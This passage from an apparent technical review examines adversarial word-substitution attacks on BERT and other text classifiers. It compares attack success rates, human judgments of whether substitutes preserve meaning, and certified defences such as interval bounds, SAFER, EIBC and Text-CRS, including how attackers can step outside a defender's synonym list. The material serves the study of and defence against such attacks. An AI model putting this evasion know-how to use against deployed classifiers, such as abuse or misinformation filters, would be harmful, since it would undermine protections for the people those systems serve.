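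Training on neighbours reduced the success of attacks with neighbours by 37% to 71%, but it reduced the success of attacks with BERT's words by only 20% on IMDB, 12% on MR, 10% on Yelp and less than 2% on SNLI. Robustness transferred about as weakly in the other direction, with training on BERT's words reducing the success of attacks with neighbours by 10% to 20%.

Part of that transfer may have little to do with synonyms. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on extra texts from two standard methods that involve no attack. One, SSMBA, hides parts of a text and fills them in with a masked language model. The other translates a text into German and back. On IMDB, SSMBA lowered the success rate of attacks with BERT's words to 59.6%, slightly further than training on attacked neighbours did. On the other three collections, training on neighbours was a little better. A modest gain against out-of-list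 words may therefore not come from the synonym list.

Yoo and Qi then ran four published attacks, TextFooler, PWWS, PSO and BAE, which take substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, two dictionaries and BERT. With two kinds of training, two models and four datasets, this gave 64 comparisons with ordinary training, and the attack succeeded less often in 59 of them. In three of the five exceptions, a BERT classifier trained on substitutes from BERT faced an attack that used a fixed list. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose the most, from 55.9% to 67.7%.

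The improvement from training on neighbours was consistent but sometimes small. BAE's success rate fell from 60.5% to 46.7% on IMDB, but only from 76.7% to 75.9% on SNLI. TextFooler still succeeded on 66.0% of the IMDB reviews, although it takes its words from the same vectors as the attack used in training, whose success rate fell to 12.7%. An attacker with looser limits or a different search can therefore undo much of the gain without a new source of words.

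Testing carry-over with old adversarial texts also makes a defense look safer than it is, because those texts target another model's weak points. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 IMDB reviews that BAE had altered to fool an ordinary BERT, and the classifier trained on neighbours labelled 78% of them correctly. When BAE attacked that classifier directly, it succeeded nearly half the time. The gap was wider for TextFooler. The classifier labelled 94% of the old altered reviews correctly, but new attacks succeeded 66% of the time.

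Training on BERT's words also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI and from 94.0% to 93.1% on IMDB, while training on neighbours left it about the same or slightly higher. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of BERT's substitutes change a text's meaning, making its original label wrong. If so, the high success rates of attacks with BERT's words include some texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

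### Training on words from several sources

A defender can also train on words that pass both tests, suiting the sentence and lying close to the original word. In the method of Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, BERT proposes substitutes, and a filter discards those whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5 to the original word's. The attack is fast enough to produce new altered texts for every batch of training data. These are the success rates of three other attacks against BERT, with BAE restricted to replacing words:

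| Attack | AG News, ordinary training | AG News, defended | IMDB, ordinary training | IMDB, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 87.6% | 25.1% | 99.0% | 75.3% |
| PWWS | 63.6% | 26.1% | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| BAE | 17.9% | 10.7% | 54.0% | 35.1% |

Robustness carries over much more on AG News than in any of Yoo and Qi's results for BERT's substitutes, and it extends to PWWS, which uses WordNet. This could be because the filter keeps the training words close to those of a fixed list, or because every batch contains fresh examples. The experiments don't separate the two. On IMDB, where longer reviews give an attacker more places to substitute words, TextFooler and PWWS still succeeded more than three quarters of the time.

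Meng and colleagues also tried adding a stage of training without labels to the defense, in which the network learns to give a text and its altered version similar vectors. This lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB only slightly, from 75.3% to 74.4%.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. Its attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and harmless ones succeeded 72.2% of the time. Training the classifier on texts from the same attack lowered this to 11.2%, while training it on texts from five other attacks lowered it to 6.1%. Variety therefore seems to have helped more than knowing the attack in advance.

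It is less clear that the attack's words were new to the classifier. The attack swaps a word for one of its 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors or alters its letters. Bespalov and colleagues adapted the five training attacks from well-known general ones, and they suggest that the unseen attack may share patterns with those five. The classifier also became worse at its ordinary task. The share of each class's tweets that it identified correctly, averaged over the three classes, fell from 71% to 64%, a serious loss for a filter meant to catch abuse.

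### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Bouri and Saoud reported that BERT with growth bound matrices had 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, twice the best figure in the 2021 benchmark (45.3%, for FreeLB++). The defense may be robust to words well beyond the defender's list, but the two figures may not be comparable. Bouri and Saoud's figure for undefended BERT, 10.3%, is identical to the benchmark's, and they may have taken it from there instead of rerunning the attack. If they attacked the defended model under tighter limits than the benchmark used, those limits would account for part of the gap.

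Their tests on smaller networks, and those of Bouri and colleagues in 2026, cover networks trained with interval bounds, which the benchmark left out. One such convolutional network scored about the same on IMDB under all three attacks. This would be the most encouraging result for certified training so far if PWWS and PSO could use any substitute in their dictionaries, but the papers leave this unclear. The 2021 experiments remain more direct evidence for substitutes from a masked language model.

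### Changes that no synonym list describes

Robustness to word substitutions can also fail to carry over to other features of language. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that the usual definition of robustness, borrowed from work on images, covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. They propose testing semantic robustness instead, which requires a classifier to handle constructions such as simple negation and sarcasm as a reader would. For instance, a sentiment classifier should classify "not a good film" as negative even though it contains "good". They generate the test sentences from templates.

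Networks trained with interval bounds often failed when the attacker used words outside the fixed synonym list. In *When to Trust AI*, a review of certification methods, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) cite this as a reason to look for guarantees that reflect meaning and not only distances between vectors.

This result is weaker evidence about synonym lists than it may seem, because La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used no list. They trained small networks on a small ball around each word's vector, with mixed results. Networks without a defense also did badly, so the experiment doesn't show that interval training caused the failures. Learning to ignore small shifts in word vectors doesn't specifically teach a network how "not" affects the rest of a sentence.

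## Do the substitutes outside the list keep the meaning?

A defender can answer that some out-of-list words change the meaning of the text. If an attacker changes "this silly film" to "this wonderful film", as BAE once did, and the classifier switches from negative to positive, the new label is correct, and "wonderful" was rightly left off the list of synonyms for "silly".

Let R(x) be the label that careful readers would give to a text x. An attack on a text that the classifier f labels correctly searches for an altered text x′ with f(x′) ≠ R(x), but f is wrong about x′ only if f(x′) ≠ R(x′). The two conditions are the same if the substitutions preserve the readers' label, so that R(x′) = R(x). If the substitutions change that label, accuracy under attack can count correct answers as errors.

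### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Papers on attacks usually assume that a text with the same meaning also has the same label. Jin and colleagues, for example, say that TextFooler preserves both. But either can change without the other:

| | Original label still right | Original label now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | "terrible" → "horrible" in a film review | "why" → "wherefore" when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English |
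| Meaning changed | "tennis" → "golf" in a sports story | "silly" → "wonderful" in a film review |

Only the last column supports the defender's answer. Replacing tennis with golf changes the meaning of a news story, but a topic classifier that then moves the story from sports to business has still made a mistake. Chiang and Lee print a news item in which TextFooler changed arthritis patients in Singapore to bursitis patients in Malaysia. The new version is false, but its subject is still medicine. A study that measures only whether the meaning is kept would let the defender dismiss too many attacks.

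### Counting synonyms among the candidates

Chiang and Lee counted how many of an attacker's candidates are real synonyms. They started from AG News items that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT classifier. For each word the attack had changed, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources. A program determined the word's sense in its sentence, and they looked up the synonyms for that sense and for the word's other senses in WordNet. These are the average numbers per 30 candidates:

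| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

At most 22% of the lists from counter-fitted vectors contain a synonym in the right sense, compared with 14% of BERT's lists when the word is visible and 8% when it is masked. By this measure, the fixed lists are better than BERT's but still poor. They also avoid antonyms, which appear in some of BERT's lists.

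Substitutes taken from WordNet can still change the meaning if the attack doesn't check the sense in which a word is used, as PWWS doesn't. In the review "I highly recommend it", the synonym "commend" matches the sense of "recommend", while "urge" and "advocate" belong to another sense. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT, with 26,600 changed words. Only 20.2% of the new words matched the original sense, and 75.4% belonged to a different one. In one item, a scientist's analysis of a politician's blood became an analysis of his "lineage". An appendix puts the matching share at 16.2% for the same attack and classifier, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are low.

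### What the filters let through

Most attacks filter their candidates, so the raw counts may make the final texts look worse than they are. Chiang and Lee therefore also tested the two most common filters.

One filter accepts a new word only if its vector is close to the old word's. The researchers measured how well this separates synonyms with the right sense from other words, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right, and recall is the share of right words that the filter accepts. The area is 1 for a perfect filter, and the researchers put it at 0.5 for a random one.

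| Right-sense synonyms against | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter catches antonyms and unrelated words but barely distinguishes between senses of a word. The value below 0.5 means that other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. A stricter threshold therefore favours swaps such as "vote" to "voted", which are often ungrammatical. Defenders have the same problem because they use the same kind of threshold to build a fixed list.

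The other filter compares whole passages with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item and compared the 15 words around the latest change with the original. Even when the replacements were random frequent words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Of four other encoders, two separated antonyms from synonyms better, while the other two, including the strongest, behaved much like the Universal Sentence Encoder.

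*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical language models, avoids similarity scores for this reason and instead checks reworded texts with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

### What readers think of the altered texts

Human ratings are a better test, but they depend heavily on what the raters are asked. Li, Ma and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of IMDB and MNLI. On IMDB, BERT-Attack's altered reviews scored 3.9 out of 5 for meaning, compared with 4.1 for the originals. The raters' majority label was right for 85% of the altered reviews and 91% of the originals. On MNLI, it was right for 70% of the altered texts and 90% of the originals.

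These meaning scores are hard to interpret. The original texts have scores too, so the scores can't simply measure how well an altered text matches its original. Li, Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues argue that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed. They showed crowdworkers both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Ten people rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and there were 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and collection.

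TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below 4, which means "agree". The genetic attack's low score matters for certificates because the standard certified list is derived from that attack. However, part of the low score may be due to the attack changing the same word repeatedly, which the fixed list rules out.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* misreports another figure from Morris and colleagues. It says that 38% of altered texts had changed in meaning, but the 38% in their paper is the share with new grammatical errors.

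Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked about single substitutions and included two attacks that take their words from BERT. They showed five crowdworkers each changed word within an 11-word window and asked whether the change preserved the meaning of the fragment. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 5 for "somewhat agree". They collected ratings for 100 substitutions per attack:

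| Attack | Source of words | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 1.85 | 3% |

Crowdworkers can misread even a direct question. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of words without a sentence, and many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a warning that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things.

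They used these ratings to estimate how many complete attacks keep the meaning. The formula is again qᵐ, as for list coverage, but q is now the share of acceptable substitutions. Averaging it over the number of words each attack changed implies that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not keep the meaning.

That estimate is less reliable than the ratings. It again treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which could make it too pessimistic. Hauser and colleagues expect it to be too optimistic instead, because readers probably judge a text with several changes more harshly than each change alone. The estimate also rejects a whole text for one poor word, even if the text's label is still obvious, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier's new answer was right.

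### How often readers change the label

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) had already reported that most attacks fool the classifier but often fail to preserve the original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured this on a larger scale. They surveyed 378 adults about reviews of up to 50 words that nine attacks had altered to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants labelled some texts as positive or negative without seeing the originals. For others, they saw both versions and rated how well the altered one kept the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). These are the results for seven of the attacks:

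| Attack | Source of words | Readers gave the original label | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |

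FGA is the faster genetic attack from Jia and colleagues' work on certificates. Neither its label figure nor TextFooler's differs significantly from the figure for unaltered texts. Readers did little better than chance for BAE and CLARE, though CLARE can also insert and merge words.

Every altered text in the survey had fooled the classifier, and there were only two labels, so a reader who did not choose the original label chose the classifier's. This happened in 28.9% of the answers for BERT-Attack and 44.6% for BAE. But readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts. If they made mistakes equally often on altered texts, the right label had changed in about 23% of BERT-Attack's texts and 43% of BAE's, compared with about 4% for TextFooler and 6% for FGA.

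The defender's answer therefore accounts for some of BERT-Attack's successes, but not most of them. On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered an undefended BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%. If the classifier was right about the new text in 23% of the successful attacks, about 61 of the roughly 80 points lost would still be real errors. This estimate is rough because the survey used much shorter texts, in which one word has more influence on the label. Some of the altered texts may also have had no clear label. Readers rated the clarity of the altered texts at 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

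Contextual substitutes can preserve meaning less well when the label depends on details. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to fool systems that detect misinformation. Annotators checked 100 successful attacks from each of six teams. These attacks came from the fact-checking task, chosen because small changes can make a true claim false. The target was a RoBERTa classifier trained on texts that BERT-Attack had altered.

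*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the results of one team, which replaced some words using a masked language model and deleted others. Annotators found that 7% of the team's texts kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The team attributes many of the changed meanings to the language model's suggestions and suspects that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. It received the lowest scores of the six teams, so its results aren't typical of all attacks.

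### Attack success under stricter limits

Researchers can also discard the doubtful substitutions and see how many attacks still succeed. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of words and then passages, and chose limits at which the average answer was roughly "agree". They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the passages, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, TextFooler's changes averaged between 3.94 and 4.18 on the five-point scale, depending on the dataset.

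Hauser and colleagues made a much milder change. They required a word similarity of at least 0.5, which TextFooler already did but the other three attacks did not. The targets in both studies were BERT classifiers without a defense:

| Attack and new limits | Texts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, limits from human ratings | IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| TextFooler, limits from human ratings | Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
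| TextFooler, limits from human ratings | MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| PWWS, word similarity of 0.5 | AG News | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| PWWS, word similarity of 0.5 | Yelp | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack, word similarity of 0.5 | AG News | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| BERT-Attack, word similarity of 0.5 | Yelp | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE, word similarity of 0.5 | AG News | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| BAE, word similarity of 0.5 | Yelp | 31.5% | 0.4% |

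Most of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News thus depend on substitutes whose vectors are far from that of the original word. These substitutes are well outside any ordinary fixed list, and the ratings suggest that most of them change the meaning.

For TextFooler, too, the limit on word similarity mattered most. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the limit on passages raised it to 45.0%.

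Hauser and colleagues found another reason for TextFooler's high success rate. The attack compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so the text can drift from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original and kept the other limits the same, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

*destroR* (2025) reports similar evidence from attacks on Bangla classifiers. It finds that replacing words with a masked language model's suggestions hardly ever works, because the suggestions seldom both pass a meaning filter and change the label. That filter is again a similarity score, and the paper says people still need to check the results.

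Some of the remaining successful attacks clearly show failures of the classifier. Morris and colleagues give the example of a negative review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive. But many of the attacks that pass the strict limits use this kind of change. Chiang and Lee found that 43% of the strict attack's substitutions against BERT on AG News were other forms of the same word, while only 4% were synonyms for the sense used in the text.

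### Valid substitutes that WordNet lacks

Counting WordNet synonyms can also make contextual substitutes look worse than they are. Chiang and Lee treat WordNet synonymy as a minimum requirement for a valid substitute, but people often choose words that are not strict synonyms. In the headline about a team that "sets" a launch date, "announces" fits well and changes the meaning only slightly. Chiang and Lee count it under "everything else" and didn't ask people to judge the words in that column.

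People who write substitutes for a word in a sentence don't limit themselves to synonyms either. When Arefyev and colleagues compared such substitutes with WordNet, they needed categories for broader terms, narrower terms, sister terms (which share a broader term, as "cat" and "dog" do) and words with no path between them in WordNet. A broader term is often acceptable, as when "vehicle" replaces "car" in a story about a theft. Sister terms are more likely to change the meaning. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that most of the substitutes language models propose for nouns are synonyms or sister terms.

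Earlier results on this task suggest that BERT finds many good substitutes. When it could see the word being replaced, its ten best proposals included almost 40% of the substitutes that people wrote for the SemEval sentences. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's low counts because BERT can propose many of the good substitutes along with many bad ones.

An attacker doesn't need most of the candidates to be valid. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News item. When the original word is visible to BERT, its candidates include 0.14 strict synonyms per position, or about 1.3 across nine positions, not counting other words that fit. None of these human studies tested whether such a word is outside the defender's list and also fools a certified model.

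Strict limits on word similarity also exclude some good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a substitution when the two words' vectors were closer, but people also accepted some substitutions with similarity well below the 0.9 limit. Success rates under the strictest limits therefore leave out some valid attacks.

There is less evidence about topic classifiers, because the ratings of substitutions in news items measure meaning and the large survey of labels covers only sentiment. Replacing one team or company with another would usually change a text's meaning but not its topic. The share of BERT-Attack's successes that are real classifier errors could therefore be higher on AG News than on film reviews.

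### Invalid substitutes inside the certified set

The defender's own list also contains few synonyms. A word's eight nearest neighbours are among its 30 nearest, so in Chiang and Lee's sample a list of eight would contain at most 0.22 right-sense synonyms per word on average. Such a list therefore includes invalid words, and it also leaves out valid ones, since it misses most of the substitutes that people write.

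The usual distance limit of 0.5 does not prevent this. It corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, or 0.75 if 0.5 is a squared distance, as Morris and colleagues' figure for the genetic attack implies. Both values are below 0.9, the similarity at which people agreed, on average, that a substitution keeps the meaning.

If the list contains an invalid substitute, a certificate can guarantee that the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose a classifier f labels x correctly and a certificate guarantees that it gives x′ the same label. If the substitutions change the correct label R, then f(x′) = f(x) = R(x) ≠ R(x′), so the classifier must be wrong about x′.

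TextFooler made a swap from its list of neighbours that may have changed the meaning. It replaced "hardly" with "just" in a negative review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT then called the review positive, and a reader might well agree. If a defender's list allowed the same swap, a certificate for the original review would guarantee that the classifier still called the new version negative.

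Such cases seem uncommon in sentiment tasks, since readers gave the original label to FGA's texts almost as often as to unaltered ones. They may be more common in tasks where the label depends on exact wording.

Training on a synonym list can also make a model keep its answer when a word change should alter it. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT on MNLI with SAFER's random synonym replacements, then ran two attacks. The first searched for synonyms that change the model's answer. The second replaced one word with an antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. Some antonyms leave the correct label unchanged, so the second attack's success rate includes some cases where the model was right.

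| Training of BERT | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Synonym replacements (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

With RoBERTa, SAFER's training raised the success of the antonym attack further, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, trains the model to give a text and its synonym version similar internal vectors and to keep the antonym version's vector far away. This made BERT much more responsive to antonyms but lost more than half of the protection against synonyms that SAFER's training had provided.

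## Can the list be extended to cover contextual substitutes?

A proof over B(x) needs substitution sets that stay fixed during the attack, but a defender may choose them based on the original sentence, because S(x, i) depends on the whole text x as well as the position i. Jia and colleagues already do this to some extent by using a language model to check each neighbour against the six words on either side. A defender could go further and use a language model to generate the substitutes.

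### Freezing a language model's suggestions

The defender would run BERT once on the original text and use its K most probable words at each position, plus the original word, as S(x, i). Interval bound propagation would then compute a box containing the vectors of these words and continue as usual, because the proof does not depend on where the words came from.

Such a list could completely cover BERT-Attack, which also collects its candidates in a single run on the original text. If the defender uses the same model with at least as many candidates, B(x) contains every text that BERT-Attack can build from words that BERT doesn't split. A certificate then proves that the attack fails on x. For split words, the defender would have to combine the pieces as the attack does and add the results to the list.

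Other attackers could leave this set easily:

- An attacker who takes 60 candidates per position has 12 words that a defender with K = 48 has not listed.
- RoBERTa ranks words differently from BERT. The defender can merge the lists of several models, but can't include a model that only the attacker has.
- Masking changes the candidates even with the same model, as it did for "sets" in the headline about a launch date.
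- BAE recomputes its candidates after each swap, so it can reach words that the run on the original text didn't produce.

The frozen list also needs a filter, because some of BERT's candidates reverse the meaning. Suppose x and y are texts with different correct labels, and some text z is in both B(x) and B(y). Certificates at x and y would give f(x) = f(z) = f(y), so the classifier would be wrong on at least one of x and y. This limit holds for every proof method and every classifier. Masked prediction makes such overlaps hard to avoid. "The film had terrible acting" and "The film had great acting" are identical once a mask hides the adjective, so BERT returns the same candidates for both. If "terrible" and "great" are among them, the classifier can't be both correct and certified on both sentences.

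The defender could filter candidates by word vectors, for example by keeping only those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. But then the language model is unnecessary, because a fixed list of all words that meet this threshold contains every candidate that could pass the filter, in any sentence, from any model and after any number of swaps. This holds as long as the attacker also compares each new word with the original one. The list would probably be much longer than eight words, and it would still exclude any good substitute below the threshold.

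### Reasoning back from the altered text

A defender who has only an altered text z can use z's certificate to draw conclusions about the original only if the list is symmetric, meaning that if b may replace a, then a may replace b. Ye and colleagues assume this symmetry.

Contextual candidates need not obey this rule. In "The film had execrable acting", BERT probably ranks "terrible" among the likeliest words, so an attacker can make that swap. But in "The film had terrible acting", a word as rare as "execrable" may not be among BERT's top 48 candidates. Changing other words in the sentence also changes BERT's input, so its candidates may differ at every position.

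The language-model filter of Jia and colleagues, which limits the drop in log-probability to 5, can have the same effect. Suppose the log-probability is −36 with a rare word and −30 with a common one. The filter allows replacing the rare word with the common one but rejects the reverse, because that lowers the log-probability by 6.

This asymmetry doesn't affect published figures for certified accuracy, because researchers compute each certificate at the original text, and the certificate covers z whether or not z's own list leads back to the original. It is a problem for a defender who has only z. If the list depends on the word alone, the defender can fix it once by adding every missing reverse entry, but with a contextual list the defender would have to search for all texts whose lists lead to z. For a 229-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 11 million possible originals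 differ from z in one word, and BERT would have to read each of them. About 6.5 × 10¹³ differ in two words.

SAFER's theorem also requires a word and its synonyms to have replacement sets of equal size. Suppose P(a) has 100 words and P(b) consists of 50 of them. Measured from b, the overlap is 50/50 = 1, so the formula would allow no shift in the votes. But half of the draws from P(a) are words outside P(b), so a label's probability can shift by 0.5.

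Making the replacement sets depend on the sentence would be worse, because changing one word would also alter the sets at other positions. If 100 positions each keep an overlap of 0.99, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A vote share could then shift by 0.63, which is too much for any lead to guarantee the prediction.

### What a longer list costs

Adding words to S(x, i) can only widen the box around their vectors. If the numbers in the vectors were independent draws from a normal distribution, a box would on average be about 3.0 standard deviations wide for nine words (the original and eight neighbours) and 4.5 for 49. Replacing eight neighbours with 48 suggestions would therefore make the boxes about 50% wider, or more if the suggestions lie further from the original word than the neighbours do. Jia and colleagues already lost eight points of ordinary accuracy on IMDB and four on SNLI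 when they trained on boxes with only eight neighbours.

A long list is a problem when it contains words that the classifier needs to tell apart, but length alone isn't an obstacle. In a small experiment with artificial texts, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same. Even when an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary, the network had a certificate for all 1,000 test sequences. It could ignore the middle words because the label didn't depend on them.

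Even lists of eight neighbours have this problem, because chains of neighbours connect "good" to "bad". Replacing one word at a time along such a chain turns "a good film" into "a bad film". If we ignore the language-model filter, a classifier with a certificate at every text along the way would have to give them all the same label. A classifier that labels both ends correctly must therefore lack a certificate somewhere along the chain.

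High certified accuracy is still possible because the texts in the middle of a chain contain odd near-synonyms and rarely occur in test data. Longer lists shorten the chains, which moves the uncertifiable texts closer to ordinary ones. If the list for "terrible" includes "great", the chain between them has a single step.

Ye and colleagues briefly suggest another extension, which they call naive. The defender adds a marker for unknown words to every word's synonym set. If the classifier reads every word outside its vocabulary as this marker, the certificate covers all such words. It still doesn't cover words in the vocabulary that are missing from the synonym list. If the attacker may change every word, any review can become a row of markers. Two reviews of equal length with opposite labels could then become the same text, so the classifier couldn't be correct and certified on both. The idea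 therefore needs a limit on how many words may change.

### Moving the listed words closer together

If longer lists make the boxes too wide, a defender can try to shrink them by changing the vectors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, do this with a method called EIBC (Embedding Interval Bound Constraint). For each word a, they measure

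D(a) = Σⱼ max |φ(a)ⱼ − φ(s)ⱼ|, with the maximum over all listed synonyms s,

which is small when the box around a is narrow. Minimising D alone would draw the whole vocabulary together through chains of synonyms. They therefore also sample M random words r and minimise

D(a) − (1/M) Σᵣ min(‖φ(a) − φ(r)‖, α) + α.

The second term pushes random words away from a until they are at distance α. A small α makes the boxes narrow but leaves unrelated words too close together, which lowers ordinary accuracy. A large α separates unrelated words better but makes the boxes wider.

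These are the certified accuracies for a convolutional network, using eight neighbours per word. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews:

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 76.7% | 88.7% | 69.2% |
| EIBC vectors, ordinary training | 72.4% | 89.5% | 66.9% |
| EIBC vectors and interval bounds | 84.8% | 93.7% | 77.0% |

Better vectors bring a large gain, and the middle row is striking because the network itself was not trained on bounds. But it had only one pass of ordinary training over the data, and further training of this kind lowered certified accuracy.

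Wang and colleagues also tested "unseen" substitutions by training on a random part of each word's synonyms and then computing certificates for all of them. As the share of synonyms in training shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly for interval training alone but stayed fairly stable for EIBC with ordinary training. At the smallest share, 10%, a word with eight synonyms had one of them in training. A defender can apparently add some words to the list after training without losing most of the certificates.

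But the hidden words came from the same eight neighbours, so this test did not include substitutes suggested by a language model. Those substitutes would be harder to accommodate, because each word has only one vector. "Hot" may be replaceable by "spicy" in a sentence about curry and by "stolen" in one about jewellery. To shrink the boxes for both sentences, training would have to move the vectors for all three words closer together, which would affect every sentence that uses them. Wang and colleagues also did not extend the method to BERT, where interval bounds are loose.

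### Charging more for distant synonyms

SAFER draws every word in a replacement set with equal probability. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) ranks a word's synonyms by vector similarity and draws the closer ones more often. In the paper's example, random copies of a text replace "good" with "excellent" more often than with "admirable".

The certificate then gives the attacker a budget. Replacing a word with its fourth-closest synonym costs 4, and the costs of all substitutions add up. With s synonyms per word, ε = 5/s, and vote shares p₁ and p₂ for the two leading labels, the attack can't succeed while the total cost is at most

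max { ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε), −ln(1 − p₁ + p₂) / ε }.

For 100 synonyms and a vote of 90% to 10%, the two values are 22 and 32, so the budget is 32. That covers replacing eight words with their fourth-closest synonyms, or one word with its 32nd-closest.

Under this scheme, even when the list is long, the attacker may not use all of it freely. With shares of 99% and 1%, the budget is 0.78 · s, which is too small for even one substitution from the far end of the list. Zhang and colleagues estimate the shares from 100,000 random copies at 99.9% confidence. If all the copies received the same label, the budget would be about 1.8 · s, enough for one such substitution but not two. A contextual substitute that is far away in the vector space would use up most of the budget or be missing from the list.

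Increasing s raises the budget but also puts more distant words into the random copies. The results for BERT, on 500 test texts from each collection, show the cost. The Amazon reviews here have two labels instead of five:

| Synonyms per word | AG News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 92.0% | 90.2% | 83.6% |
| 250 | 91.2% | 87.6% | 78.8% |

Poor synonyms often change the verdict of a film review, but many of them leave the topic of a news item intact. These certified accuracies are reported without a budget and apparently count certificates of any size. Certified accuracy falls as the required budget grows, eventually to zero.

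How much of the budget a swap uses also depends on its direction. Two words are equally similar in both directions, but "terrible" may be the second-closest synonym of "execrable" while "execrable" is the 40th-closest synonym of "terrible". A budget that covers the attacker's swap may therefore not cover the reverse swap.

Text-CRS also certifies against changes that no substitution list describes. It shuffles words at random to defend against reordering, drops words at random for deletion, and adds random noise to the word vectors for insertion. With BERT and the lowest noise, certified accuracy on IMDB was 92.2% for reordering, 91.4% for deletion and 90.8% for insertion.

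The certificates for insertion and deletion also require shuffling the whole text, so the classifier has to work without word order. Losing word order does little harm when the task is to recognise a topic or a reviewer's opinion. It would presumably do more harm in a task like SNLI, where the classifier has to distinguish "the dog chased the man" from "the man chased the dog".

The insertion certificate also covers substitutions, and it needs no synonym list because it limits only how far the vectors move, but the distance it covers is short. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between words and their nearest neighbours in BERT's vector space. With a vote of 90% to 10%, a radius of 2 is at the upper end of what their noise levels allow. That radius includes about 53% of a word's five nearest neighbours but only 11% of its 50 nearest.

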